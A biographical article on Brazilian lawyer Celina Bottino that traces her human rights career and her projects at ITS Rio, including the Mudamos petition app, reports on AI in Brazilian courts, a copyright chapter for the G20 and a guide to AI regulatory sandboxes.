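# Celina Bottino: from human rights law to project director at ITS Rio

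## Legal education and human rights work before ITS Rio

Celina Bottino is a Brazilian lawyer and project director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that researches technology, law and public policy. Her later work there includes projects on artificial intelligence, but she trained in human rights law and her other known posts were in that field. She has been a researcher at Human Rights Watch in New York, a supervisor at the human rights clinic of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio, a consultant to Harvard's human rights clinic, and a researcher at ISER, a non-governmental organisation in Rio.

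Nearly all of this information comes from one short biography, which appears in almost the same words on the websites of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a network that promotes online platforms owned by their workers and users. People usually write such biographies themselves, so the two copies are best read as a single statement, probably Bottino's own. Neither copy is dated or gives years for any of her posts. The few available dates come from two other pages, both connected with Harvard Law School, where she has a different surname.

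### Degrees and names

Bottino earned her first degree, in law, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). Law is an undergraduate subject in Brazil, so this degree was her professional training. The year she graduated is unknown.

The biography lists her second degree as a master's in human rights from Harvard. CopyrightX's *Celina Beatriz Mendes de Almeida* (2013), a profile on the website of an online copyright course that Harvard Law School runs, describes it more exactly as a 2010 LL.M. with a focus on international human rights. An LL.M., or Master of Laws, is a general graduate degree that lawyers usually take after a first law degree, so its name doesn't include human rights. The Harvard programme lasts one academic year, which would put her there in 2009–10.

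Celina Bottino is very probably the same person as Celina Beatriz Mendes de Almeida, the subject of the CopyrightX profile, but this is an inference from their closely matching careers. The name Bottino does not appear in the profile, which shortens her name to "Celina Beatriz", and Mendes de Almeida does not appear in either copy of the biography. Both women are lawyers trained in Brazil who earned a Harvard master's focused on human rights, worked at Human Rights Watch and then ran projects at ITS Rio. Mendes de Almeida was "project lead" there in December 2013, and Bottino was project director at some later date. Brazilians often have several surnames and use different ones in different settings, so the different surnames are weak evidence against the match. ITS Rio is also unlikely to have employed two Celinas with the same history.

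The year of Bottino's LL.M. and the fellowship that took her to Human Rights Watch are recorded only under the name Mendes de Almeida. Without the link between the two names, her education and early career would have no dates.

### The Kaufman fellowship and Human Rights Watch

Harvard Law School's list of fellowships that its students and recent graduates won in 2010 includes "Celina-Beatriz Mendes De Almeida LLM '10", who received the Irving R. Kaufman Fellowship to work at Human Rights Watch in New York. The fellowship was Harvard's, although CopyrightX's description of her as a "former Kaufman fellow at Human Rights Watch" could suggest otherwise. The law school provided a year's salary, and the winner chose an organisation to work for.

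The money originally came from Walter Annenberg, a magazine publisher, who gave $1 million to honour his friend Irving Kaufman, a federal appeals judge. The Harvard Crimson (1989) reported that the law school planned to pay $10,000 stipends to graduates who took low-paid public sector jobs, to supplement their salaries. Harvard already had a separate scheme that reduced or forgave such graduates' debts.

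Twenty-five students and recent alumni received fellowships in 1999, each worth between $1,000 and $5,000 a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Law School Awards Fellowships to Fund Public Service Law Careers*. Harvard Law School (2000) announced 22 more the following year, still with the support of the Annenberg gift. These awards were too small to live on and served mostly as recognition. By 2010 the list had only five winners, and the fellowship provided a full year's pay.

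It is unclear how Harvard paid for five salaries. A $1 million endowment that pays out 5 percent a year yields $50,000, which might cover the salary of one junior public interest lawyer. Either the fund had grown a great deal by 2010 or the law school was adding money from elsewhere. The amount Bottino received is also unknown.

Bottino was the only LL.M. graduate among the five winners and the only one to join an international organisation. The other four held Harvard's main three-year law degree and went to American organisations working on American matters, among them the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute. Part of the law school's description did not fit her, since it mentioned a year's salary for a third-year student or a judicial clerk. At least one other LL.M. graduate has since used the fellowship for international work.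 Harvard Law School lists a member of the class of 2024 who joined TRIAL International in Geneva as a Kaufman fellow.

Human Rights Watch is the only international non-governmental organisation in Bottino's biography. It began in 1978 as Helsinki Watch, which covered Europe and Central Asia. By the time of its *World Report 2011*, it had added divisions for the other main regions of the world and programmes on subjects such as children's rights, refugees and arms. Donations from individuals and foundations fund it, and it takes no government money.

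Human Rights Watch staff investigate abuses, publish their findings and rely on that evidence to press governments to change. In the introduction to that year's report, Kenneth Roth, then the organisation's executive director, argued that governments usually violate rights for a reason, such as fear of losing power, and that public pressure works by making violations more damaging to them. He considered private dialogue useful where a government wants to respect rights but lacks the means. Where the will is missing, he argued, dialogue alone lets the government look cooperative while nothing changes. He counted Brazil among the democracies that preferred quiet diplomacy.

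Bottino's research topic there is unknown. The biography gives only the word "researcher" and the city, with no division, country or subject. It also omits the fellowship, but "researcher" and "Kaufman fellow" very likely refer to the same job, with the fellowship funding her research.

No known Human Rights Watch report credits her. The *World Report 2011*, which covers 2010, lists well over a hundred contributors, including most of the organisation's staff, but does not list her under either surname. This is weak evidence about what she did. She graduated in 2010, so she would have arrived well into the year, and she may not have counted as staff because Harvard paid her salary. Without a credit, the evidence for her post is Harvard's list and biographies that she probably wrote or approved. Harvard's list is more reliable because the law school was paying her, but it records only where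 she was going to work.

### The clinics at FGV and Harvard

Two of her other posts were at human rights clinics, which are law school programmes where students do supervised work on real cases or investigations.

Bottino was a supervisor at the clinic of FGV, a private Brazilian institution of higher education and research with a law school in Rio. In a 2018 interview in Rio with Bello, Bragato and colleagues, a clinical law professor described teaching at a different clinic. The professor first presents a case in class, and the students then work on it under the professor's supervision. The course combines legal doctrine and legislation with practical skills, which students build through seminars, presentations and debates. The supervisor in this model is both a teacher and the lawyer responsible for the students' work. How FGV divided up the job is unknown.

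Brazilian clinics also do more than litigate. The *Regimento Interno* (internal rules, 2024) of the Clínica de Direitos Humanos da UFPR, at the Federal University of Paraná, treats research, teaching and public outreach as inseparable. The clinic's methods include strategic litigation (bringing a case for its effect beyond the people directly involved), advocacy, monitoring, training and "street law" (teaching the public about its legal rights). This work is grouped into broad lines, each with a student coordinator. If the FGV clinic was similar, a supervisor there would have run research and public campaigns as well as cases. But the Paraná rules come from another university and date from at least a decade after Bottino is likely to have worked at FGV.

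The "Harvard Human Rights Clinic" in the biography is presumably the law school's International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic is one half of the Human Rights Program, which Harvard founded in 1984; the other half is academic, according to the program's *Annual Report 2017-2018*. Students work in teams. Between weekly meetings, their work includes research, analysis, writing, interviewing and planning, according to Harvard Law School's *International Human Rights Clinic*.

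Bottino was a consultant at the clinic, which suggests she gave outside help on a particular project. The clinic did a lot of work in Brazilian prisons, so it had use for a Brazilian lawyer. Harvard Law School's *At a deadly prison in Brazil, students document human rights violations* describes a visit to Urso Branco, a prison in the Amazonian state of Rondônia. Two uprisings there in 2002 left at least 38 people dead, and another massacre followed in 2004. The Organization of American States responded by ordering "provisional measures" to protect people at immediate risk. James Cavallaro, who directed the Human Rights Program, made the visit with Fernando Delgado, a 2008 graduate, and Clara Long, a student in the class of 2011.

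Delgado, who was born in Brazil, kept working in the country's prisons for years as an instructor at the clinic. Harvard Law School's *Undermining injustice, one prison visit at a time* describes how he argued before the inter-American human rights system, negotiated with officials and stayed in touch with prisoners' families. Bottino does not appear in the published accounts of this work. Her consultancy may have involved prisons, but only her nationality and the clinic's interests suggest this.

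### ISER and work on children's rights

Bottino was a researcher at the Instituto de Estudos da Religião (ISER), the Institute for the Study of Religion, which has long studied violence, public security and human rights as well as religion. The biography gives no further detail about her work there.

Bottino has no identifiable human rights publications from this part of her career. No known report from FGV's clinic, Harvard's clinic or ISER credits her, whether as Bottino, Mendes de Almeida or Celina Beatriz. Clinics and non-governmental organisations often publish under the institution's name and thank individuals only in the acknowledgements, so she may well have contributed to reports that are hard to trace to her.

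The biography also describes her as an associate of the "Children's and Adolescent's Rights Protection" in Rio. The Berkman Klein Center's copy adds that she is a director of the Darcy Vargas Foundation, which runs a school for more than 150 children. Both roles appear in the present tense, so she held them alongside her job at ITS Rio, but it is unknown when she took them up.

### The order of the posts

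Harvard's list of fellowships is undated, but it mentions a clerkship with "Justice Elena Kagan", who joined the US Supreme Court in August 2010, so the list probably dates from that month or later. If Bottino went to Human Rights Watch soon after graduating, her year there would have ended in the second half of 2011. By December 2013, when CopyrightX last updated its profile of her, she was a former fellow and had a post at ITS Rio.

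That leaves roughly two years between the fellowship and the first record of her at ITS Rio. The biography lists Human Rights Watch first, then FGV, the Harvard clinic and ISER. If the list is chronological, she held the last three posts in those two years, which is possible if some were part-time or short. But many biographies list the most recent post first. If this one does, she was at ISER first, then advised the Harvard clinic and supervised at FGV, all before the LL.M., and Human Rights Watch came last. The list could also just start with the best-known name.

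The CopyrightX profile mentions her Human Rights Watch fellowship and none of the other three. This might mean that they came later, but the profile is only two sentences long, and the writer may have left them out for space. Some of the work could have overlapped with her first years at ITS Rio, since people often supervise or consult for a clinic alongside another job. The only dated sequence is her LL.M. in 2010, then Human Rights Watch, then ITS Rio by the end of 2013.

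## Joining ITS Rio and its work on petitions and courts, 2013 to 2021

Bottino joined ITS Rio in 2013, apparently the year it was founded. The entry *Institute of Technology and Society of Rio* in Devex's directory of development organisations gives 2013 as the founding year, and the CopyrightX profile places her there by December.

The founders included two law professors, Ronaldo Lemos and Carlos Affonso Souza. Their biographies appear in a workshop participant list from about 2015 on the website of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. Lemos, the executive director, helped create the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights of internet users. Souza had co-founded a technology centre at FGV, where Bottino supervised at the human rights clinic, and he taught at PUC-Rio, where she studied. Lemos also has a Harvard LL.M. She could have met them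 through any of these places, but no source explains how she got the job.

Some of the work that funders credit to ITS Rio is older than the institute. *ITS Rio*, by Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that supports the institute, describes the institute's team collecting public comments on the draft Marco Civil in 2008. The founders must have done this elsewhere, most likely at FGV.

Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes the institute as a civil association modeled on an independent think tank. ITS Rio says its mission is to help Brazil and the Global South respond well to digital technology and share its benefits widely. It does research, teaches, and argues for policies that protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge. It draws its staff from several universities and has consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. By 2016 it had a Global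 Policy Fellowship Program, according to its *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017).

Ford Foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade* records the earliest known grant, $200,000 for work on an open and free internet from July 2013 to June 2015. Luminate's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* lists $575,000 over two years from 2017, $900,000 over three years from 2019 and $80,000 in 2021, although Luminate's other account dates the first of these to 2016. The two larger Luminate grants covered "algorithmic accountability", so the institute had money for work on automated decisions several years before the AI projects that carry Bottino's name.

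### From project lead to project director

Bottino was at first a researcher and project lead, and she is project director in both copies of her biography. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium copy dates from 2016 or later, because it uses the name "Berkman Klein Center", which the Harvard centre adopted that year. She could have been promoted at any time after December 2013. The 2015 workshop list includes several of her colleagues but not her, though it covers only people connected with that event.

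No known source sets out the duties of the post. ITS Rio had separate coordinators for subjects such as privacy and democracy, so the project director probably oversaw work across several subjects. Her biography describes her as "developing research in the human rights and technology field", which suggests she did research as well as management.

Her roles outside the institute are just as hard to date. CopyrightX works partly through affiliated courses in other countries, and she probably taught or helped to run one in Brazil. Her profile lists only her job at ITS Rio. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium copy describes her as affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center but gives no years or title. Her directorship of the Darcy Vargas Foundation appears only in the Berkman Klein Center copy, so she may have taken it up between the two versions, or an editor may have cut it from the other for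 length.

The child-rights association is harder to identify because its name appears only in English and looks like a literal translation. The equivalent Portuguese phrase is standard in Brazilian law and would fit many organisations.

No known source names Bottino in connection with either of the institute's two best-documented projects of these years: Mudamos, an app for signing citizens' bills, and a 2020 report on AI in the courts. Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre for internet statistics, interviewed her colleague Marco Konopacki as the person responsible for Mudamos, and the acknowledgements of the courts report thank ITS Rio as a whole. She may well have overseen both projects if she was already project director, but the only evidence that she did is her title.

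### Mudamos

Brazil's 1988 constitution lets voters propose a law by collecting signatures. A federal bill needs signatures from 1 percent of the electorate, spread over at least five states, with at least 0.3 percent of the voters in each. Santos (2024) calculated in *Ciberdemocracia e lei por iniciativa popular digital no Brasil*, a case study of the app, that this comes to 1,473,063 signatures for an electorate of 147.3 million.

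A municipal bill needs signatures from 5 percent of local voters. ITS Rio's *Mudamos* gives the requirement as 60,000 signatures for a state and 300 for most municipalities. But 300 signatures would be enough only in towns with up to 6,000 voters. A city with half a million voters would need 25,000.

Santos counted only four laws that had begun as citizens' bills. The best known is the 2010 Clean Record law, which bars politicians who have committed certain offences from standing for office for eight years. All four went through Congress under the names of sitting politicians, because the Chamber of Deputies had no practical way to check the signatures. Konopacki told Cetic.br that the idea for the app came when Marlon Reis, a former judge and anti-corruption campaigner, told Lemos how hard it was to collect signatures on paper. ITS Rio built the app with prize money from Google and launched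 it in April 2017.

To register, a user enters a name, date of birth, taxpayer number and voter number, and confirms the phone by text message. Signing a bill uses a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone and produces the signature. The public key is sent with the signature so anyone can check that the two match. The phone also has to solve a small mathematical puzzle for each signature. One person barely notices this, but it slows down anyone who tries to submit thousands of false signatures.

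ITS Rio publishes the list of signatures for each bill with personal details partly hidden, and gives the full details to the legislature. Anyone can download the list and check it on the Mudamos website. Every day the institute registers the lists in a blockchain, a public record in which each new block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Changing an old entry would invalidate all the later fingerprints, so nobody, including ITS Rio, could add or remove names unnoticed.

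The blockchain can't verify that names were genuine when they were entered, which depends on the registration checks. The keys identify the phone that signed, but not the person holding it. The app's help page understated the chance of fraud by calling it "practically zero". Santos judged the app more reliable than paper, but he did not test the cryptography and relied largely on ITS Rio's documents to assess it.

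*Mudamos App* (Pogrebinschi, 2017), an entry in a database of democratic experiments in Latin America, reported more than 100,000 downloads of the app. One signature from each of those users would have given a federal bill about 7 percent of the signatures it needed. In May 2017, the city council of João Pessoa, in the north-east, became the first to adopt the app.

According to Konopacki, users sent in many ideas but no bills. ITS Rio responded with events modelled on hackathons, where people turned ideas into draft laws. By 2020 it had closed the public submission form and was accepting proposals only from organised groups, because individuals' bills attracted fewer signatures. Santos regretted the change because it made it harder for an ordinary citizen to author a law.

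The most serious setback came in the Federal District, which contains Brasília. Its legislature blocked a bill called "Câmara mais barata" ("a cheaper chamber") after refusing some of the signatures collected through the Mudamos app. Some lacked a taxpayer number, address or voter number, and the app did not use ICP-Brasil, the official system of digital certificates. ITS Rio took the legislature to court and lost. The court held that the legislature had followed its own procedure, without deciding whether digital signatures were valid.

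ITS Rio could fix the missing details, but the demand for official certificates was harder to meet because very few Brazilians had them. Santos argued that requiring them would defeat the purpose of the app. He thought the remaining obstacle might be a lack of political will. Internet access was another limit. In 2018, about 79 percent of households were online, but fewer than 39 percent of people aged 60 or over used the internet. Those who were offline could still sign on paper.

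It is unclear whether Mudamos still runs. Santos last visited its signature-checking page in December 2022, and there is no later sign of activity. He does not name any law that began as a petition on the app.

### The 2020 report on AI in the courts

Brazil's courts had a backlog of 78 million cases in 2020, more than 4,000 for each of the country's about 18,000 judges. The CNJ had let the 92 courts it oversees develop their own AI tools but did not have a clear picture of what they had built. Six master's students at Columbia University spent the spring semester of 2020 on the problem, with the CNJ as their client and ITS Rio as their partner.

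ITS Rio's *The Future of AI in The Brazilian Judicial System* describes the result as the most comprehensive study of the subject so far, but the evidence behind it was thin. The students had planned to do most of their research in Brasília and Rio, but the trip was cancelled because of the pandemic. They interviewed CNJ technical staff, data protection lawyers and a few judges, of whom the report lists four, two from the state of Acre and two from the federal courts. Otherwise, they relied on published research and examples from countries such as Canada and Estonia.

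ITS Rio published the report, which lists ten tools, some still in testing. Victor, at the Supreme Federal Court, sorts legal documents, and Poti, in Rio Grande do Norte, blocks and unblocks bank accounts. The students found no tool that decided cases without a judge.

They concluded that the main obstacle to sharing these tools was the courts' incompatible case management software. Federal courts alone used at least eight systems, and a tool built for one had to be adapted to work on another. The CNJ wanted every court to move to its system, the PJe, but many resisted. The CNJ's platform for sharing AI models, Sinapses, worked only with the PJe.

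The students recommended that the CNJ adopt common principles for all courts, including human oversight, transparency and data protection, and that judges keep the final decision. They wanted the different systems to exchange data, as in a European project that connects national courts without replacing their software. They also proposed regular forums for court technologists, rules for buying tools from private companies, and tests of each tool's accuracy and fairness.

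To find out which tools existed, they wrote an 18-question survey about each tool's purpose, training data, ownership and use of personal information. It is unclear how well they tested the survey, because one passage describes a trial with court technology chiefs from a list that ITS Rio supplied, but the conclusion mentions only internal testing.

### What the CNJ has decided since

The CNJ issued its first rules on AI, Resolution 332, in August 2020, a few months after the students finished. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026), an Oxford University guide to AI in criminal justice, the resolution discouraged predictive AI in criminal cases, with narrow exceptions. One influence was *Loomis v Wisconsin*, an American case about using a risk score in sentencing.

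In March 2025 Resolution 615 replaced it, mainly because judges and their staff had begun to use generative AI. In 2024, for example, a judge signed a criminal judgment containing invented case law that a clerk had obtained from ChatGPT. The new resolution classifies systems by risk and requires human oversight, transparency and explanations that users can understand. The CNJ also set up a national committee to supervise compliance.

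Some of these measures resemble the students' proposals. The CNJ now has common principles, and it counted 178 AI initiatives in its survey for 2024. The students had noted the lack of a central database, which the CNJ addressed in 2022 by requiring courts to use a single tool, Codex, to extract case data. But nothing shows that the students' report led to these measures. The students took many of their principles from international guidelines that the CNJ could also read, and courts were not yet using generative AI when the report was written. Checking whether courts follow the rules remains difficult, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

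## Artificial intelligence projects, 2022 to 2026

### The public defender project

In July 2022 ITS Rio began working on an AI tool with the public defender's office of the state of Rio de Janeiro. The office represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, including patients who sue for medicines or treatment. ITS Rio wanted to use the office's records of these lawsuits to help the defenders, and to produce a model that other public bodies could copy. The German consulate in Rio supported the project.

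ITS Rio called its method an "operational sandbox", which tests the technology itself in a limited setting. *Modelo de Desenvolvimento de IA para o ecossistema de Justiça Brasileiro* (2023), ITS Rio's toolkit for the project, compares this to a company trying out a new payment system in a single branch. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, tests how rules apply to a new product, so it needs a regulator.

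A committee guided the work, with members from the defender's office, the public health institute Fiocruz and its national school of public health, the Institute for Health Policy Studies, and PretaLab, a non-governmental organisation. After some training in AI, the members drew up eight questions for the tool to answer and ranked them by importance. The developers then estimated how much work each would take.

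The committee most wanted to know which medicines and treatments patients requested. But that information was in the text of the petitions, which the office stored as PDFs. Extracting it would have required language-processing software that defenders would have had to help train. The committee instead chose its second question, whether the defendants were public or private bodies. That question needed the least work because the answer was already in the office's database.

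Even so, the team found that on average 42 percent of the values were missing across the 113 variables it examined. It excluded 53 variables because more than half of their values were missing.

The team extracted 13,812 entries, each for a person or organisation involved in a case, including the plaintiffs. The number of lawsuits is much smaller, and the toolkit's table of defendants per case adds up to 3,075 lawsuits. ITS Rio's *AI Development Model for the Brazilian Justice Ecosystem*, a web page about the project, refers to 6,070 "cases" with an organisation as a defendant, but the toolkit gives this figure as the number of such defendants.

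The toolkit counts 5,907 public bodies, 162 private companies and 163 organisations of unknown type among those sued. Public bodies make up 94.8 percent of the total. Excluding the unknowns raises their share to the "over 97%" given on the web page. Municipal bodies alone made up 56 percent.

ITS Rio acknowledged that the result was unsurprising. Brazil has a universal public health system, and municipalities usually deliver its services. People poor enough to need a public defender are unlikely to have private health insurance. The figures don't show what patients asked for or whether they won.

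Nearly all of the completed work was ordinary data analysis. The team counted defendants, used company registration numbers to classify them, and wrote scripts to extract data from the database, along with a data dictionary explaining each field. ITS Rio refers to "our AI", but the toolkit describes language processing only as a possible next step. The web page also mentions searching cases for 7,000 medicines but doesn't explain the method. That could have involved AI, but a simple text search might have been enough.

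Lack of time was one reason for the modest result. The office began delivering the data on 7 November 2022, and ITS Rio handed over its work on 20 January 2023. The office relied on the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro for most of its computing, so the university had to help extract and anonymise the records. The delays forced ITS Rio to change its plans for testing the tool, although the office and the committee validated the results.

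The committee also found that lawsuits record the needs of people who reach a defender, which may differ from the needs of the population. Better software wouldn't solve this problem. A health department that set its priorities from the database could overlook patients who never sue. The committee recommended training staff to explain this to public managers.

Bottino's role in the project is unknown because the toolkit does not name any ITS Rio staff. According to the toolkit, the institute's 2020 report on AI in the courts informed the CNJ's Resolution 332. This is evidence of a link, but it comes from the report's own publisher.

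Public defenders have since held a consultation on a national AI strategy. Data Privacy Brasil warned in its response, *Estratégia de Implantação da Inteligência Artificial pelas Defensorias Públicas do Brasil* (2025), that AI could worsen human rights violations. It recommended that defenders' offices explain how their systems work and what data they use, especially for generative AI and machine learning. These concerns would matter more for a tool that read petitions than for one that counted defendants.

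### The copyright chapter

Bottino co-wrote a chapter about copyright with Florian Martin-Bariteau, Lívia Vabo and Julia Olival. It appears in *AI20* by Mazin, Sylvan and colleagues, a set of recommendations to the G20 group of major economies. *AI20* followed a conference in Rio in July 2024, which ITS Rio organised with German research institutions. The chapter doesn't show who wrote which part, so its views can't be attributed to Bottino alone.

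Martin-Bariteau, Bottino and their co-authors see a conflict over training data. AI developers need varied, high-quality material, or their systems will represent some cultures and languages poorly and produce more misinformation. But developers should also respect copyright and communities' traditional ways of sharing knowledge. The authors leave open whether developers may train on protected works without permission, and want an international discussion to find the balance.

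They are much firmer on authorship, arguing that only humans can be authors and so an AI system can't hold copyright. People have used computers to create works for decades, and the law has treated the person as the author and the computer as a tool. They would apply the same approach to AI and protect a work to the extent of the human contribution. The output of a simple prompt would get no protection, while a more complex creation could qualify. They don't say how much human work would be enough.

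They would also protect users who unknowingly receive an infringing output. The company providing the tool would be liable unless the user had specifically asked for something that infringed another person's rights.

The chapter recommends opt-out tools for authors whose works end up in training data. It also proposes watermarks that identify the data behind an output, so auditors can check whether developers have complied with their licences. It suggests that writers and artists could register with AI companies and be paid directly, as on streaming platforms, or be paid through a global licence. But it concedes that payment "seems impossible under the current technological state", partly because developers disclose so little about their data.

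This concession also weakens the watermark proposal. A watermark can show that a machine made an image, but it can't list the works that influenced the image unless the developer can identify them. Opting out puts the burden on authors, and it may come too late for works that developers have already used.

The chapter's main proposal is for the G20 to ask the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, to hold a diplomatic conference. Governments would use it to amend the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The authors argue that different national laws would let AI developers choose the country with the most favourable rules, and that companies might neglect smaller markets.

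The most serious objection is that the conference would probably fail. A revision of the Berne Convention requires a unanimous vote, so one government could block it, and the last full revision was in 1971. The paper cites WIPO's treaties on books for blind people and on genetic resources as evidence that WIPO can secure agreement. But both were new treaties, which bind only the countries that join them.

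The paper doesn't address the unanimity rule. Its argument about national differences is a partial reply, since a separate treaty would be easier to adopt but would let developers move to countries that stayed out. The G20 could also endorse human authorship and opt-out tools as good practice without waiting for a treaty. Payment for training data most needs a binding agreement, but the paper offers the fewest proposals on that issue.

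### The guide to regulatory sandboxes

In July 2025 ITS Rio published *How to Structure an Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox?* (Alves, 2025), a guide for Brazilian officials by Cristina Alves, a researcher at the institute. Bottino edited it with João Victor Archegas, who coordinates the institute's work on law and government technology. The British government supported the guide, which draws on British experience.

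Alves divides a sandbox into four phases. One of her examples is Emergent Energy, a British company that wanted households with solar panels to be able to sell electricity directly to their neighbours. It took part in a sandbox run by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

1. **Objectives and scope.** The regulator decides what it wants to learn, who can take part and what limits to set. In Emergent Energy's case, one issue was whether local trading could work without the usual supply licence.
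2. **Design and selection.** The regulator publishes its criteria, chooses participants and gives them a handbook. It also appoints a manager to answer questions and keep a record of the process.
3. **Testing.** Each participant submits a test plan with measures of success and an analysis of the risks. Ofgem can limit the scale of a trial and monitors the results.
4. **Exit.** The product enters the market, gets more time or is dropped. The regulator then publishes a report and considers whether to change its rules.

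Alves also estimates how long each step takes. The whole process would last 21 to 34 months if a regulator did the steps one after another, with only three or four of those months spent on the tests. Many of the steps could overlap.

Ofgem allowed Emergent Energy to operate without the usual licences and to use flexible prices, provided it met safety and consumer protection conditions. Alves discusses this exemption under the exit phase, as a result of the testing. But the final results are not due until May 2027, so the exemption looks more like permission to run the trial. The case is an example of how a regulator can relax a rule, but it is too early to tell whether doing so worked.

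It also isn't an AI case. Alves's other two detailed examples are an app for young people with eating disorders and a platform for sharing data about malicious websites, and she doesn't describe either as using AI. A better example comes from her interview with Reuben Binns, formerly of Britain's data protection regulator. A company wanted to test its facial recognition system for racial bias, but many people assumed the law barred it from using data about race for this purpose. The regulator's lawyers found that an existing provision on equality monitoring allowed it, so the sandbox clarified the law without suspending any of it.

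Alves interviewed current and former staff of British regulators, who had reason to think well of their own schemes. The guide doesn't include interviews with participating companies, consumers or critics. Mazin and colleagues are more sceptical in the sandbox chapter of *AI20*. They describe the record of financial technology sandboxes as mixed and list several ways an AI sandbox could do harm.

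One danger is regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Alves recommends published criteria, progress reports and a role for civil society, which would make capture harder. But she also wants regulators to promote innovation, work closely with participants and judge the results themselves. A regulator that has promoted its sandbox has a reason to call it a success. Mazin and colleagues recommend an independent review team, with a public advocate where trade secrets prevent full disclosure.

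A sandbox could also weaken people's rights. Mazin and colleagues cite a 2023 French law that let police test automated video surveillance despite objections from human rights groups. Alves's safeguards include risk assessments, audits and limits on data collection. However, she accepts that a regulator may relax some consumer protection rules during a test, and she doesn't explain who would compensate anyone harmed. Mazin and colleagues want the regulator to settle liability and remedies in advance.

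The guide does more to protect competition. It recommends clear entry criteria, help for small companies and publication of the results. Mazin and colleagues go further and propose licences that would give others access to technology improved in the sandbox. They also warn that public bodies could come to depend on one supplier, a risk that Alves doesn't cover.

Some of this caution already appeared in ITS Rio's own work. *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, which ITS Rio wrote with a law faculty laboratory at the State University of Rio de Janeiro in response to a government consultation, argues that human rights treaties still apply when a regulator suspends other rules. It also recommends equal treatment for participants and a committee from several sectors, with public reports of its meetings. The guide would have been stronger with more detail on these points.

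### The ANPD sandbox and Brazil's AI bill

The consultation was the first step towards a sandbox at the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. In October 2023, the ANPD, in partnership with CAF, a Latin American development bank, invited contributions through *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil*. The ANPD proposed a programme of 18 to 24 months. ITS Rio and its partner suggested allowing up to 36 months for complex technologies such as generative AI.

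The sandbox has since become a pilot with participating companies. The ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem*, an undated document online by August 2026, shows that the training phase is over and sets out six cycles of testing. The first cycle collects information and prepares the test environment. In each later cycle, participants describe their systems, the team tests them, and each participant receives a written assessment to guide the next round. The ANPD expects to have regulatory proposals after the sixth cycle. The number of cycles completed so far is unclear.

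A team at the University of São Paulo designed the method, which gives the pilot some of the outside expertise that Mazin and colleagues recommend. But the ANPD's sandbox commission approved it, so the review isn't fully independent. The tests include deliberate attempts to make systems fail and checks on whether companies have properly disguised personal data. The team also tracks the risks that remain after companies make changes, and participants need a plan for stopping a project.

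The pilot is meant to help companies comply with data protection law, including a provision that lets people request a review of automated decisions. This is closer to Binns's facial recognition example than to Emergent Energy's exemption.

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would set stricter rules for riskier systems. The December 2024 version that Alves quotes would also require the authorities to promote and authorise AI sandboxes, either on their own initiative or when qualifying organisations request them.

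The bill was before a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in late 2025. The committee held a seminar in Curitiba on 22 October, which Carneiro, Fernandes and Diniz summarize in *Informação Técnica*. The committee stage is the latest confirmed, and the bill may have advanced since.

### Bottino's post and stated views

Bottino was still ITS Rio's director of projects in July 2025, according to her biography in the guide. The biography describes her as coordinating projects on freedom of expression and privacy and does not mention AI. ITS Rio's *Reports* lists other AI publications, including a proposal for a Brazilian AI safety institute, but does not credit them to her or any other individual.

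The biography also lists her at the "Center for the Defense of the Rights of Children and Adolescents" in Rio, a clearer name for the child-rights association in her older profiles. It describes her job as a supervising attorney at FGV's human rights clinic in the present tense, while the Berkman Klein Center profile uses the past tense. She may have returned to the clinic or never left, or the difference may be a translation error.

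Of these documents, the copyright chapter comes closest to stating Bottino's own views on AI. As a co-author, she endorsed its positions on human authorship, protection for users and a new copyright conference, though any of them could have started with another co-author. The sandbox guide is weaker evidence of her views because she edited it, and an editor may not agree with everything in a text.
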